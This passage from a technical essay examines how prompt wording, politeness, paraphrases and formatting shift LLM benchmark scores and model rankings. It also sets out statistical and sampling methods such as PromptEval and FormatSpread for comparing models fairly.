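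This objection doesn't justify every strict method. The very low rank correlations on multiple-choice questions came from comparing option probabilities, where the model writes no reply for anyone to use. A 15-token limit is also the tester's choice, unless the real application has one too. But a human reader would also count Vicuna's empty answers on TruthfulQA and Llama 2-Chat's refusals of rude prompts as failures.

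Studies from 2026 still find sensitivity to prompt framing that formatting failures can't fully explain. In Choi's product-search test, Qwen3 8B's scores varied between paraphrases even though almost all its labels were valid. The large models that Hwang and colleagues tested sometimes gave contradictory answers when a question was reversed.

Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a second reworded instruction, keeping the template and the longer limit. All five models scored 3 to 11 points lower than with the first rewording, and Llama 2-Chat fell from 81.3 to 77.3. The second wording invited the model to say it was unsure, so some of the loss may come from models answering that way.

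In other cases, an apparent weakness in the model depends on the layout of the test. Li and Ni found that Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, when the prompt had no worked examples. With two examples placed just before the question, Llama lost by 16.6 points. The drop in Llama's score disappeared when they presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a chat.

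## What do unequal reactions do to a comparison on one benchmark?

If a prompt lowers one model's score more than another's, it changes the gap between them and sometimes which model wins. On one English exam, GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2-Chat 70B ranged from 3 to 23 points depending on how polite the prompt was. On a set of everyday requests, GPT-3.5 trailed Llama 2-Chat 7B by 8 points with the original wordings but matched it on the average of eleven wordings.

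### Splitting a score into parts

The score of model $m$ on prompt $p$ can be written as a sum:

$$s(m,p) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $\beta_p$ is the prompt's average minus $\mu$. The model-by-prompt interaction, $\gamma_{mp}$, is positive when the prompt suits this model better than it suits the others. The last term, $\varepsilon_{mp}$, is noise from random generation and the limited number of questions.

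Subtracting model B's score from model A's on the same prompt gives

$$s(A,p)-s(B,p) = (\alpha_A-\alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ap}-\gamma_{Bp}) + (\varepsilon_{Ap}-\varepsilon_{Bp})$$

The prompt effect $\beta_p$ cancels out, so a prompt that lowers every model's score by 10 points doesn't affect the comparison, however sensitive the models are. The interaction remains, so a gap measured on one prompt may not hold on another. The order reverses when the interaction favours the weaker model by more than the difference in their averages, so a much smaller interaction is enough when the models are close.

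With only one score for each combination of model and prompt, we cannot tell the interaction between model and prompt from noise. Separating the interaction from the noise requires repeated runs or an independent estimate of the noise.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a similar breakdown, with the model and the prompt as separate sources of variation. It argues that the prompt's own effect and its interactions are what matter, and that both are small in its data compared with other sources. Evaluators should therefore check for a large interaction rather than assume one.

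### GPT-3.5's lead on the politeness exam

Exam scores that Yin and colleagues collected at eight levels of politeness show how unequal reactions affect a comparison. The table lists the scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 70B. The last column is GPT-3.5's lead at that level minus its average lead of 8.36 points, so it includes noise.

| Level | GPT-3.5's lead | Prompt effect on both models | Interaction's effect on the lead |
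|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 4.91 | +4.15 | −3.45 |
| 7 | 3.06 | +3.38 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 5.73 | +1.68 | −2.63 |
| 5 | 7.25 | +1.03 | −1.11 |
| 4 | 6.12 | +1.39 | −2.24 |
| 3 | 10.42 | +0.82 | +2.06 |
| 2 | 5.86 | +0.80 | −2.50 |
| 1 (insult and threat) | 23.49 | −13.23 | +15.13 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than Llama 2-Chat at every level, but a test using only level 7 would have shown a fairly small lead, and one using only level 1 a very large one. The level 1 prompt lowered the two models' average score by 13 points, which doesn't affect the comparison, but it also widened GPT-3.5's lead by 15 points because it hurt Llama 2-Chat much more. Llama 2-Chat also lost more in log-odds between levels 8 and 1 (1.13, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5), so the result isn't a product of the percentage scale.

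Without level 1, the average lead falls from 8.36 to 6.19, but the choice of model seems to matter more. The difference between the models accounts for a third of the variation in the 16 scores from all eight levels, and for 78% when that one prompt is left out.

The true lead depends on how often users send abusive prompts, so neither average measures it. Averaging over the eight levels treats one request in eight as abusive. If one in a hundred were abusive and the other levels were equally common, the expected lead would be 6.36 points.

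Chance doesn't explain all of the variation in the lead among the seven milder prompts either. With 5,700 questions, each lead has a standard error of about 0.9 points, but the seven leads have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, mostly because of the low value at level 7 and the high one at level 3.

An interaction of this size doesn't always matter. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also varied by 10 points across the levels, from 14.42 to 24.54, but GPT-4 scored higher at every level. The ranking of Llama 2-Chat 70B and its base model did change. The chat model scored 0.4 points higher at levels 7 and 8, and the base model scored higher at all the others, by between 0.6 and 22.8 points. Whether Meta's tuning appears to have lowered the model's exam accuracy therefore depends on the prompt, although the smallest of these differences are within the noise and the base model's prompts had slightly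 different wording.

### A deficit that disappears

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 7B change order in the paraphrase test by Cao and colleagues. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last column is calculated from the other two and excludes the original wording.

| Model | Original wording | Average of all eleven | Average of the ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 32.23 | 29.18 | 28.88 |
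| Gemma 7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 31.19 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 27.48 | 23.97 | 23.62 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 25.61 | 19.52 | 18.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.56 | 21.82 | 21.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.46 | 19.96 | 20.21 |
| Gemma 2B | 16.32 | 15.27 | 15.17 |

GPT-3.5 trails Llama 2-Chat 7B by 8.15 points on the original wordings, but leads it by 0.44 on the average of all eleven wordings and by 1.30 on the paraphrases alone. Llama 2-Chat 7B also falls behind Mistral, and Gemma 7B takes first place from Llama 2-Chat 70B. The other 18 of the 21 model pairs keep their order, including those among the three Llama 2-Chat models. Cao and colleagues note that the original wording ranks models reliably within a family but less reliably across families.

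Noise probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 caught up. For a typical request, each model's scores varied across the wordings with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which includes randomness in the replies and in the judge's verdicts. The benchmark has about 100 requests, so if the original wordings were no different from the paraphrases, a model's average on them should be within a point or two of its average on all eleven wordings. On the original wordings, Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 6.1 points above its average and GPT-3.5 scored 2.5 below. The gap between them therefore shifted by 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because the published standard deviations are averages and the most variable requests add disproportionately to the error, but chance would still be unlikely to produce a shift this large.

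The 0.44-point lead is almost no evidence that GPT-3.5 is the stronger model. With about 100 requests, a win rate near 20% can have a standard error of up to 4 points, so a new set of requests could easily put either model ahead. The test does give good evidence that the original wordings favoured Llama 2-Chat 7B.

Models also differed in which requests made their scores unstable. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive for a model if its best and worst scores differed by more than a set threshold. When they compared the seven models in pairs, on average fewer than a fifth of the requests that were sensitive for at least one model in a pair were sensitive for both.

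*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the three models react differently to the same framing. It compared 18 sentences added to prompts, some encouraging, some provocative and some critical. One encouraging sentence clearly worked best for Vicuna, while three different encouraging sentences worked best for GPT-3.5. A critical sentence was the least effective for Llama 2, and a different critical sentence was the least effective for Vicuna. The 18 sentences make 153 pairs, so some of the significant differences may be due to chance. Still, a benchmark that included the sentence that worked best for Vicuna would give it an advantage that the other two models didn't share.

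### How often the order changes in newer models

Brittlebench (Romanou et al., 2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, ranked six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on each task before and after a single type of alteration. The order changed in 63% of cases.

That figure includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlations measure the size of the changes. Without worked examples, padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original ranking. Among six models, moving one model three places while the rest keep their order gives a correlation of 0.66. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.94 for a single swap between neighbours. Rankings were steadier with worked examples, but even the mildest alterations changed the order in about half of the tasks.

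Unequal losses explain these changes. The worst padding lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points on average but lowered the smaller Qwen3 4B's by only 7.2. If the same padding was the worst for both, it would erase any lead of less than about 9 points for the larger model. Two alterations together could lower Qwen3 8B's MMLU accuracy by as much as 45%, whereas the models' original scores differed by only about 2% to 10%.

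Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they couldn't separate the effect of changing the prompts from random variation in the answers. Without knowing how often the ranking changes when the prompts stay the same, we can treat 63% only as an upper limit on the effect of the alterations.

They also calculated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers came from changes to the prompt rather than from differences in question difficulty. The share was around half for most open models and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares don't show whether a ranking will change, because each is calculated for one model at a time. Prompt changes could account for half of the variation in each of two models while their scores still rose and fell together.

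One weak model can also make a whole group look fragile. Under the worst alteration of each type, the six open models lost 6.0 points on average and the two proprietary ones lost 3.9. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the most fragile of the six, the open models' average loss is 5.0, and the gap between the groups shrinks by about half. A claim that open models are more sensitive would therefore depend largely on one small Llama model.

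Kamal and colleagues tested whether four model families, run at temperature zero, differed in which kinds of prompt change made their answers less consistent. The test statistic was 617, when a value of about 18 would be typical if there were no such difference. Qwen's answers, for example, stayed more consistent than the others' when the answer options were reordered. The test measured how consistently each model answered, so it doesn't show how often a prompt change would make a different model the most accurate.

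Even small prompt effects can reorder models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, scored 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. For the median model, the overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, which is only 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet individual models moved by up to seven places. The rankings had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.683, a correlation that depends on how many pairs of models keep their order. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap is

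$$\frac{1-\tau}{2} = \frac{1-0.683}{2} \approx 0.16$$

or about 17 of the 105 pairs. Most of the crossings were in the middle of the table, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart. The more specific prompts raised average scores, perhaps because they contained extra instructions, so these may not all be framing changes in the strict sense.

Rankings look much steadier after averaging over many prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the answers of 15 models to 100 questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. They tested every pair of models for a difference to work out each model's plausible ranks. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated the prompts as a sample from a larger set of possible prompts, but the ranks overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger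 set, and any of three models could then have ranked fourth.

This doesn't conflict with the reversals on single prompts. If one model's lead over another varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as GPT-3.5's did over the seven milder politeness levels, the average lead over 100 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.23 points. The result also shows that differences between models depend on the subject as well as the prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini found almost no significant differences among the 15 models on virology, but they found several distinct groups on clinical knowledge.

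### When a judge gets the reworded prompt

An interaction can also come from the grading, because a model that judges answers has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers of four models fixed and tested the original judge prompt and four paraphrases of it.

| What the judge scored | Average $\tau$ between rankings | Rewordings that changed the winner | Changes in rank |
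|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0.0% |
| Replies on general topics | 0.83 | 1 of 4 | 10.0% |
| Replies in persona-based dialogue | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 10.0% |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 40.0% |
| Correctness of answers about a passage | 0.18 | 3 of 4 | 43.3% |

For answers about a passage, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. For everyday dialogue, the models' ranking never changed.

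This is surprising, because the judges' individual scores were less stable for dialogue. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement between the prompt versions with Fleiss' $\kappa$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across all the judge models, it averaged 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the type of judge prompt used on everyday dialogue. In terms of the decomposition, rewording the dialogue prompt may have made the judge stricter or more lenient towards all four models alike, which would change their scores but not their order. The models may also have been further apart on that task.

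The models that answered questions about a passage may have been nearly equal, in which case small random changes would be enough to reorder them. Each ranking used only 100 answers, though Subasic and colleagues averaged their results over three separate sets. To check the noise in individual scores, they ran the same judge prompt five times at a temperature near zero and got a $\kappa$ of 0.89, far above the average of 0.40 across rewordings. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the same prompt gave only 0.39, so a researcher who used that setting could see as much disagreement without rewording anything.

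### When each model gets its own prompt

Shared sensitivity is harmless only if both models receive the same prompt. If model A gets prompt $p$ and model B gets prompt $q$, the difference between their scores also contains $\beta_p - \beta_q$, so a generally better prompt can be mistaken for a better model. In an extreme example from the politeness exam, GPT-3.5 outscored Llama 2-Chat 70B at all eight levels, but its score at level 1 (51.93) was lower than Llama 2-Chat 70B's at level 7 (55.26).

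Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied this problem in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. They tested six small models on 11 datasets with around 40 prompts for each. Any of the six could rank first, including the one that normally came last, when it got its best prompts and the other five got their worst.

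No public leaderboard works that way, because developers choose prompts only for their own models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen therefore present the result as an upper limit. In a more realistic test, one model got its best prompts while the others kept their defaults. With this advantage, a model called bge-large rose from fifth place to third. A developer could produce that change without meaning to mislead anyone, by publishing the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the prompts tried, although the BGE models' default prompts gave unusually low scores on several tasks.

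Comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the open chat models partly resemble this case, because each model gets its own chat template and sometimes its own system text.

### Tests of behaviour

The same problem affects tests of what a model is inclined to do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots tried to change people's views on immigration and the minimum wage. Some were simply told to persuade, and others were told to rely on information. This changes more than the framing, because the instruction itself is new, but it clearly shows an interaction between model and prompt. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

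| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |

GPT-4.1 was the second most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The change in each model's score between prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so only GPT-4.1's change is clearly different from zero. Averaged over the four models, the information prompt made almost no difference (16.7 against 16.4). A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the choice of prompt didn't matter.

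Earlier research found that the information prompt was the most persuasive of eight. Chen and colleagues used the same text and found no overall benefit, so a prompt that brings out a risky ability in one set of models may hide it in another.

Smaller changes of wording also reordered models in a test of how they handle faulty tools. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models factual questions, then gave them the output of a lookup tool that was sometimes wrong. When the tool contradicted a correct first answer, the four instruction-tuned models kept that answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. On average, Llama 3.1 8B did best and Qwen2.5 7B did worst. But no ranking of the models held under all three wordings of the instructions, even though the questions and tool output stayed the same.

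Varlamov and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random generation isn't the cause of the instability. Part of it may come from the design, because a question counts towards this measure only if the model first answers it correctly, and the wording of the instructions can affect that first answer. The models are therefore not always compared on the same questions, and a new wording can change which questions count for each model.

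In a safety test, this kind of interaction could change which model looks safer. Suppose model A complies with 20% of harmful requests and model B with 15%. If a preamble asking for an expert's answer raises B's rate to 25% and leaves A's unchanged, B becomes the more dangerous model. A developer who tested only the plain requests would choose B, and users who had learned to add the preamble would get more harmful answers than A would have given them.

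## How should models that react differently be compared?

For most purposes, the fairest way to compare models is to give them the same set of prompts and report the average difference between their scores. Measuring how badly a model can do, or how well it could do after prompt tuning, requires a different summary, and a different model may then come out ahead. Sampling methods can estimate any of these summaries from a small fraction of the full set of replies.

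### One prompt, a shared set or each model's best

Giving every model the same single prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but models react differently to the same wording, so the prompt can favour one of them. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 16 instruction-tuned open models, including Vicuna 13B, on ten simple language tasks from the LMentry benchmark. On four of the ten, Vicuna scored at least 1.6 standard deviations higher with the benchmark's own instructions than its average over paraphrases. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, never gained as much as one standard deviation from the original instructions, and on one task it scored 3.8 standard deviations below its average with them. A test that used only those instructions would probably have overstated Vicuna's performance.

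When models are compared on a shared set of prompts, wordings that favour one model partly offset wordings that favour another. This takes more computation, and someone has to choose the set. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write their paraphrases, and Cao and colleagues used GPT-4. A model may do better on wordings that it, or a close relative, would produce.

Giving each model its own best prompt resembles what a company does when it builds a product around one model. A shared prompt could penalise a model for a weakness that the company's engineers would quickly fix by changing the prompt. But with separate prompts, the result depends on how hard the tester searched for each one. The comparison is fair only if the tester searches equally hard for every model's prompt and scores the chosen prompts on questions that weren't used to choose them.

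Under any of these schemes, "the same prompt" means the same user message. Each open model should still receive that message in its own chat template.

### Average, worst and best case

A shared set of prompts gives several scores for each model, and the tester has to summarise them. In the invented scores below, a different model comes first under each method of summarising.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Worst | Best |
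|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 48 | **66** | 48 | 72 |
| Model Y | 62 | 64 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 62 | **60** | 64 |
| Model Z | 84 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 43 | 59 | 43 | **84** |

The average suits ordinary use, where people phrase the same request in many ways, and it should give more weight to common wordings. The worst case matters for a service that has to work for people who know nothing about prompting, so its operator would choose Y. A developer who will tune one prompt and keep it fixed should choose Z.

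Cao and colleagues' paraphrase test produced the same kind of split. Llama 2-Chat 13B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on average and in the best case, but slightly lower in the worst case. The test used about 100 requests, so the worst-case difference could easily be due to chance.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products that serve many tasks and let users see or write the prompts. With all scores between 0 and 1, it is

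$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

so a model loses credit when its average falls far below its best. X scores 0.68 in the example, and Y and Z both score 0.63. Nothing forces this particular way of weighing the two, and a tester who cares more about the average could reasonably use another.

"Worst case" can mean two things. In the table above, it means the lowest score from any single prompt on the whole benchmark. Cao and colleagues instead took the worst wording for each request separately, which gives a lower figure. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only with prompt A and question 2 correctly only with prompt B. Each prompt scores 50%, but taking the worst prompt for each question gives 0%.

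Like the spread, the worst case depends on how many prompts the tester tries. A low percentile mostly avoids this problem. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests the 5th percentile for users with no skill at prompting, the median for typical performance and the 95th percentile for an expert prompt writer.

### Scoring every model on many prompts

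Multi-prompt evaluation, as Mizrahi and colleagues carried it out, has four steps.

1. A language model writes a few hundred paraphrases of each task's instruction. GPT-3.5 did this by rewording the original and by working from a description of the task.
2. A person removes the paraphrases that change the task. About 10% failed this check on LMentry and 16% on a harder benchmark, which left an average of 240 and 175 per task.
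3. Every model answers the same random sample of 100 questions with each paraphrase.
4. The tester computes the average, the best and the combined score.

Vicuna's results show why it matters whether models are compared by their best score or their average. On a task about rhyming words, Vicuna tied with Falcon-7B-Instruct for first place among the 16 models, with a best score of 0.74. But across all the paraphrases, Vicuna averaged only 0.15 and Falcon 0.17. A developer who found the best paraphrase could have made Vicuna one of the best models for this task, while someone who typed an ordinary instruction would usually have got an answer that was marked wrong. Some of those answers may have been marked wrong only because the scoring script didn't recognise their format.

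The manual check in step 2 barely affected the rankings. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings with and without the faulty paraphrases ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, excluding one task that seems to have had a scoring error. A tester with little time could therefore skip the check when ranking models, though the faulty paraphrases might still affect the scores.

Mizrahi and colleagues used fewer replies to estimate the scores of GPT-3.5 and three older OpenAI models. To estimate the average score across paraphrases, they drew a random paraphrase for each question and repeated the whole test 20 times. To find the best of about 175 paraphrases, they tried all of them on 10 questions, the top 100 on another 10, and the top 10 on the rest. With 100 questions, that search needs 3,550 replies instead of 17,500. GPT-3.5's scores on these tasks varied widely with the wording. When asked which of two words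 was longer, it scored 0.04 with one instruction and 0.70 when the same instruction put quotation marks around the words.

### Estimating scores from a fraction of the replies

Running 100 prompts on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million replies per model. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate all 100 scores from a small share of those replies. It treats each model separately.

First, the tester chooses which combinations of prompt and question to run. The sampling rule keeps them balanced, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts. The tester marks the replies and fits a formula in which each prompt $i$ has a helpfulness $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

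$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Exam designers use similar formulas to compare pupils who sat different questions. The fitted probabilities then stand in for the combinations that nobody ran. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are $J$ questions, the estimated score of prompt $i$ is

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{untested}} \sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j)\Big)$$

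Sorting the 100 estimates gives the median and other percentiles. Adding information about each prompt's text usually improved the estimates, because results on one prompt could then help estimate results on similar prompts.

With only 200 replies per MMLU subject, under 1% of the full number, most versions of PromptEval estimated the median accurately. Each prompt was tested on only two questions, so scoring it by its own replies would have given 0, 50 or 100%. The extreme percentiles needed more replies. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the total at two to four times the replies in an ordinary single-prompt test, or roughly 28,000 to 56,000 on MMLU. PromptEval's advantage over simple averaging shrank when they cut the set to 20 prompts.

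The formula assumes that a helpful prompt makes every question easier by the same amount in log-odds. If one prompt helps with algebra and another with history, the estimates for individual questions will be wrong, although the errors may cancel in a prompt's total. PromptEval therefore isn't suited to estimating the worst case for each question.

The same method also works for the prompts given to a judge model. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 judge prompts for comparing four models of similar ability, including Llama 2-Chat 70B, and estimated the spread of scores from about 2% of the judgments. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the judge prompts.

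### Searching for the best and worst formats

A tester who wants only the best and worst scores can search for them directly. FormatSpread, the algorithm Sclar and colleagues used to measure how much layout changes affect a score, uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

It uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing trials among options of unknown quality. For each format, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round it draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. A format that has done badly rarely produces the highest draw, so the algorithm spends few questions on it, while a format with little data is still tested occasionally.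 In the second half of the search, the algorithm picks the format with the lowest draw instead and reuses the results from the first half.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 replies. With 51,200 replies, Thompson sampling estimated the spread in accuracy to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the same number of replies equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another search method came within 11. Sclar and colleagues used 40,000 replies per task on GPT-3.5, which cost under $10 on average.

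A simpler search that keeps making small improvements to one format wouldn't work well. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did about a third of the time, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order.

FormatSpread is a poor guide to typical performance because it is designed to collect most of its replies from formats that look extreme. PromptEval or a random sample of prompts is better for estimating average performance.

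### Is the best prompt still the best on new questions?

Another problem with comparing best prompts is that the best prompt often changes with the questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks on five random samples of questions. They turned off random generation, so the changes came from the questions. The table gives their results with 200 questions per sample.

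| Model and benchmark | Rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

Rankings on MMLU were more stable only for Qwen, although Du and colleagues describe them as more stable without that qualification. In every row, the overall order of the prompts was far more consistent across samples than the choice of top prompt. The bad prompts stayed near the bottom, while the good ones had similar scores and kept changing places. If two equally good prompts lead to different verdicts on 20% of 200 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 3.2 points, enough to reorder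 nearly equal prompts.

They recommend a more cautious way to choose. Instead of the prompt with the highest average score $\bar{s}_i$ over $K$ samples, it takes the one with the highest value of

$$\bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores and $z$, which they set to 1, controls the penalty for unsteadiness. To test the rule, they chose a prompt on four samples and scored it on the fifth. The rule beat the plain average in 6 of 18 settings, lost in 4 and tied in 8. Its largest gain was for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions (31.2% against 22.8%), but with 100 questions it did slightly worse there. The evidence that it helps is therefore weak.

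The winning prompt may change depending on which questions are used to choose it. This does little harm to a comparison of models if the top prompts are about equally good, since any of them would get a similar score on new questions. Reporting the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it does more harm, because that score is partly due to chance.

The prompt that scores highest may often also be the one whose score varies least. *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a 2026 analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores also had scores that varied less when the style changed. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because scores that average near 100% can't vary much.

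### Making the models less sensitive first

Another approach is to reduce each model's sensitivity before comparing the models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of doing this on eight small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 52 tasks and ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

Batch calibration worked best. It averages the log probability a model gives each answer option over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the option's score. If a format makes the model favour "A" on every question, the subtraction removes that preference. The method significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. But it also pushes the model towards using all the options equally often, so it did badly when one answer was right 90% of the time.

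Averaging the option probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could reduce the average. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread on only one model. Penalising inconsistent answers during that training made both accuracy and spread worse. The remaining method, which penalises answers that change when random words in the prompt change, had the worst average rank for performance.

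These methods need the model's probabilities or weights, so a tester could apply them to Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna but not fully to GPT-3.5. A tester who calibrated only the open models would be comparing improved systems with an unimproved one. Majority voting avoids this problem because the tester only has to ask each question in several formats and take the most common answer. On ten of the tasks, it cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. Without voting, the spreads for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were 16.1 and 19.0.

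Open-ended replies have no most common answer, so Cao and colleagues averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings of a request. With this method, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 31.36, compared with its usual average of 29.18 and worst case of 9.38. The 13B model scored 17.26, well below its usual average of 23.97. Generating each reply also took several times as much computation. Such a score measures the model and the averaging together, so it is useful only to someone who will run the model that way.

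### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a comparison between an open model and an API model only if the report gives enough detail about the test.

- The exact version of each model. "GPT-3.5" named several models over time, and "Vicuna" covers two different base models.
- The chat template, ideally as the full text that one open model received for one question. A template error can change a score by more than any framing under study.
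- The system text, even if there was none. Mizrahi and colleagues left API models out of their main test partly because providers reportedly alter prompts before the model reads them. A tester can't rule that out, but can at least record what was sent and when.
- The decoding settings, including temperature, reply limit and number of runs, and whether the model wrote its answer or the tester compared option probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found a standard deviation across formats of 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities.
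- The answer-extraction rule, with its code or the judge's prompt. The same replies can get very different scores under another rule.
- Refusals and unreadable replies, counted separately for each model and prompt. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether Llama 2-Chat refused the insulting exam prompt or answered it badly.
- The difference between the models on the same questions and prompts, with a confidence interval.

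Pairing makes the last figure more precise, because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard. Suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. Treating the scores as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 points. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the questions, the paired standard error is $\sqrt{0.20/1000}$, or 1.4 points. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about twice as many questions.

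When a test uses several prompts, the interval should also allow for the choice of prompts. The tester can draw new sets of prompts and questions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recompute the average difference each time. The middle 95% of these averages gives an approximate interval. Drawing only new questions would show only how the models compare on these particular prompts.

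The first five items take almost no extra work, because the tester already has the information. Checking 200 replies by hand for refusals and grading errors takes less than two hours at half a minute each. The extra prompts account for most of the expense. Twenty prompts on 1,000 questions need 20,000 replies per model, half the number that Sclar and colleagues bought from GPT-3.5 for under $10 per task. Running each prompt three times would triple the cost, and long written reasoning would cost far more.

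If this takes too many replies, a tester can draw one prompt at random for each question and give both models the same prompt. That takes 1,000 replies per model, the same as a single-prompt test, and still estimates the average difference over the whole set of prompts. The interval will be wider, and the result won't show either model's best or worst case.
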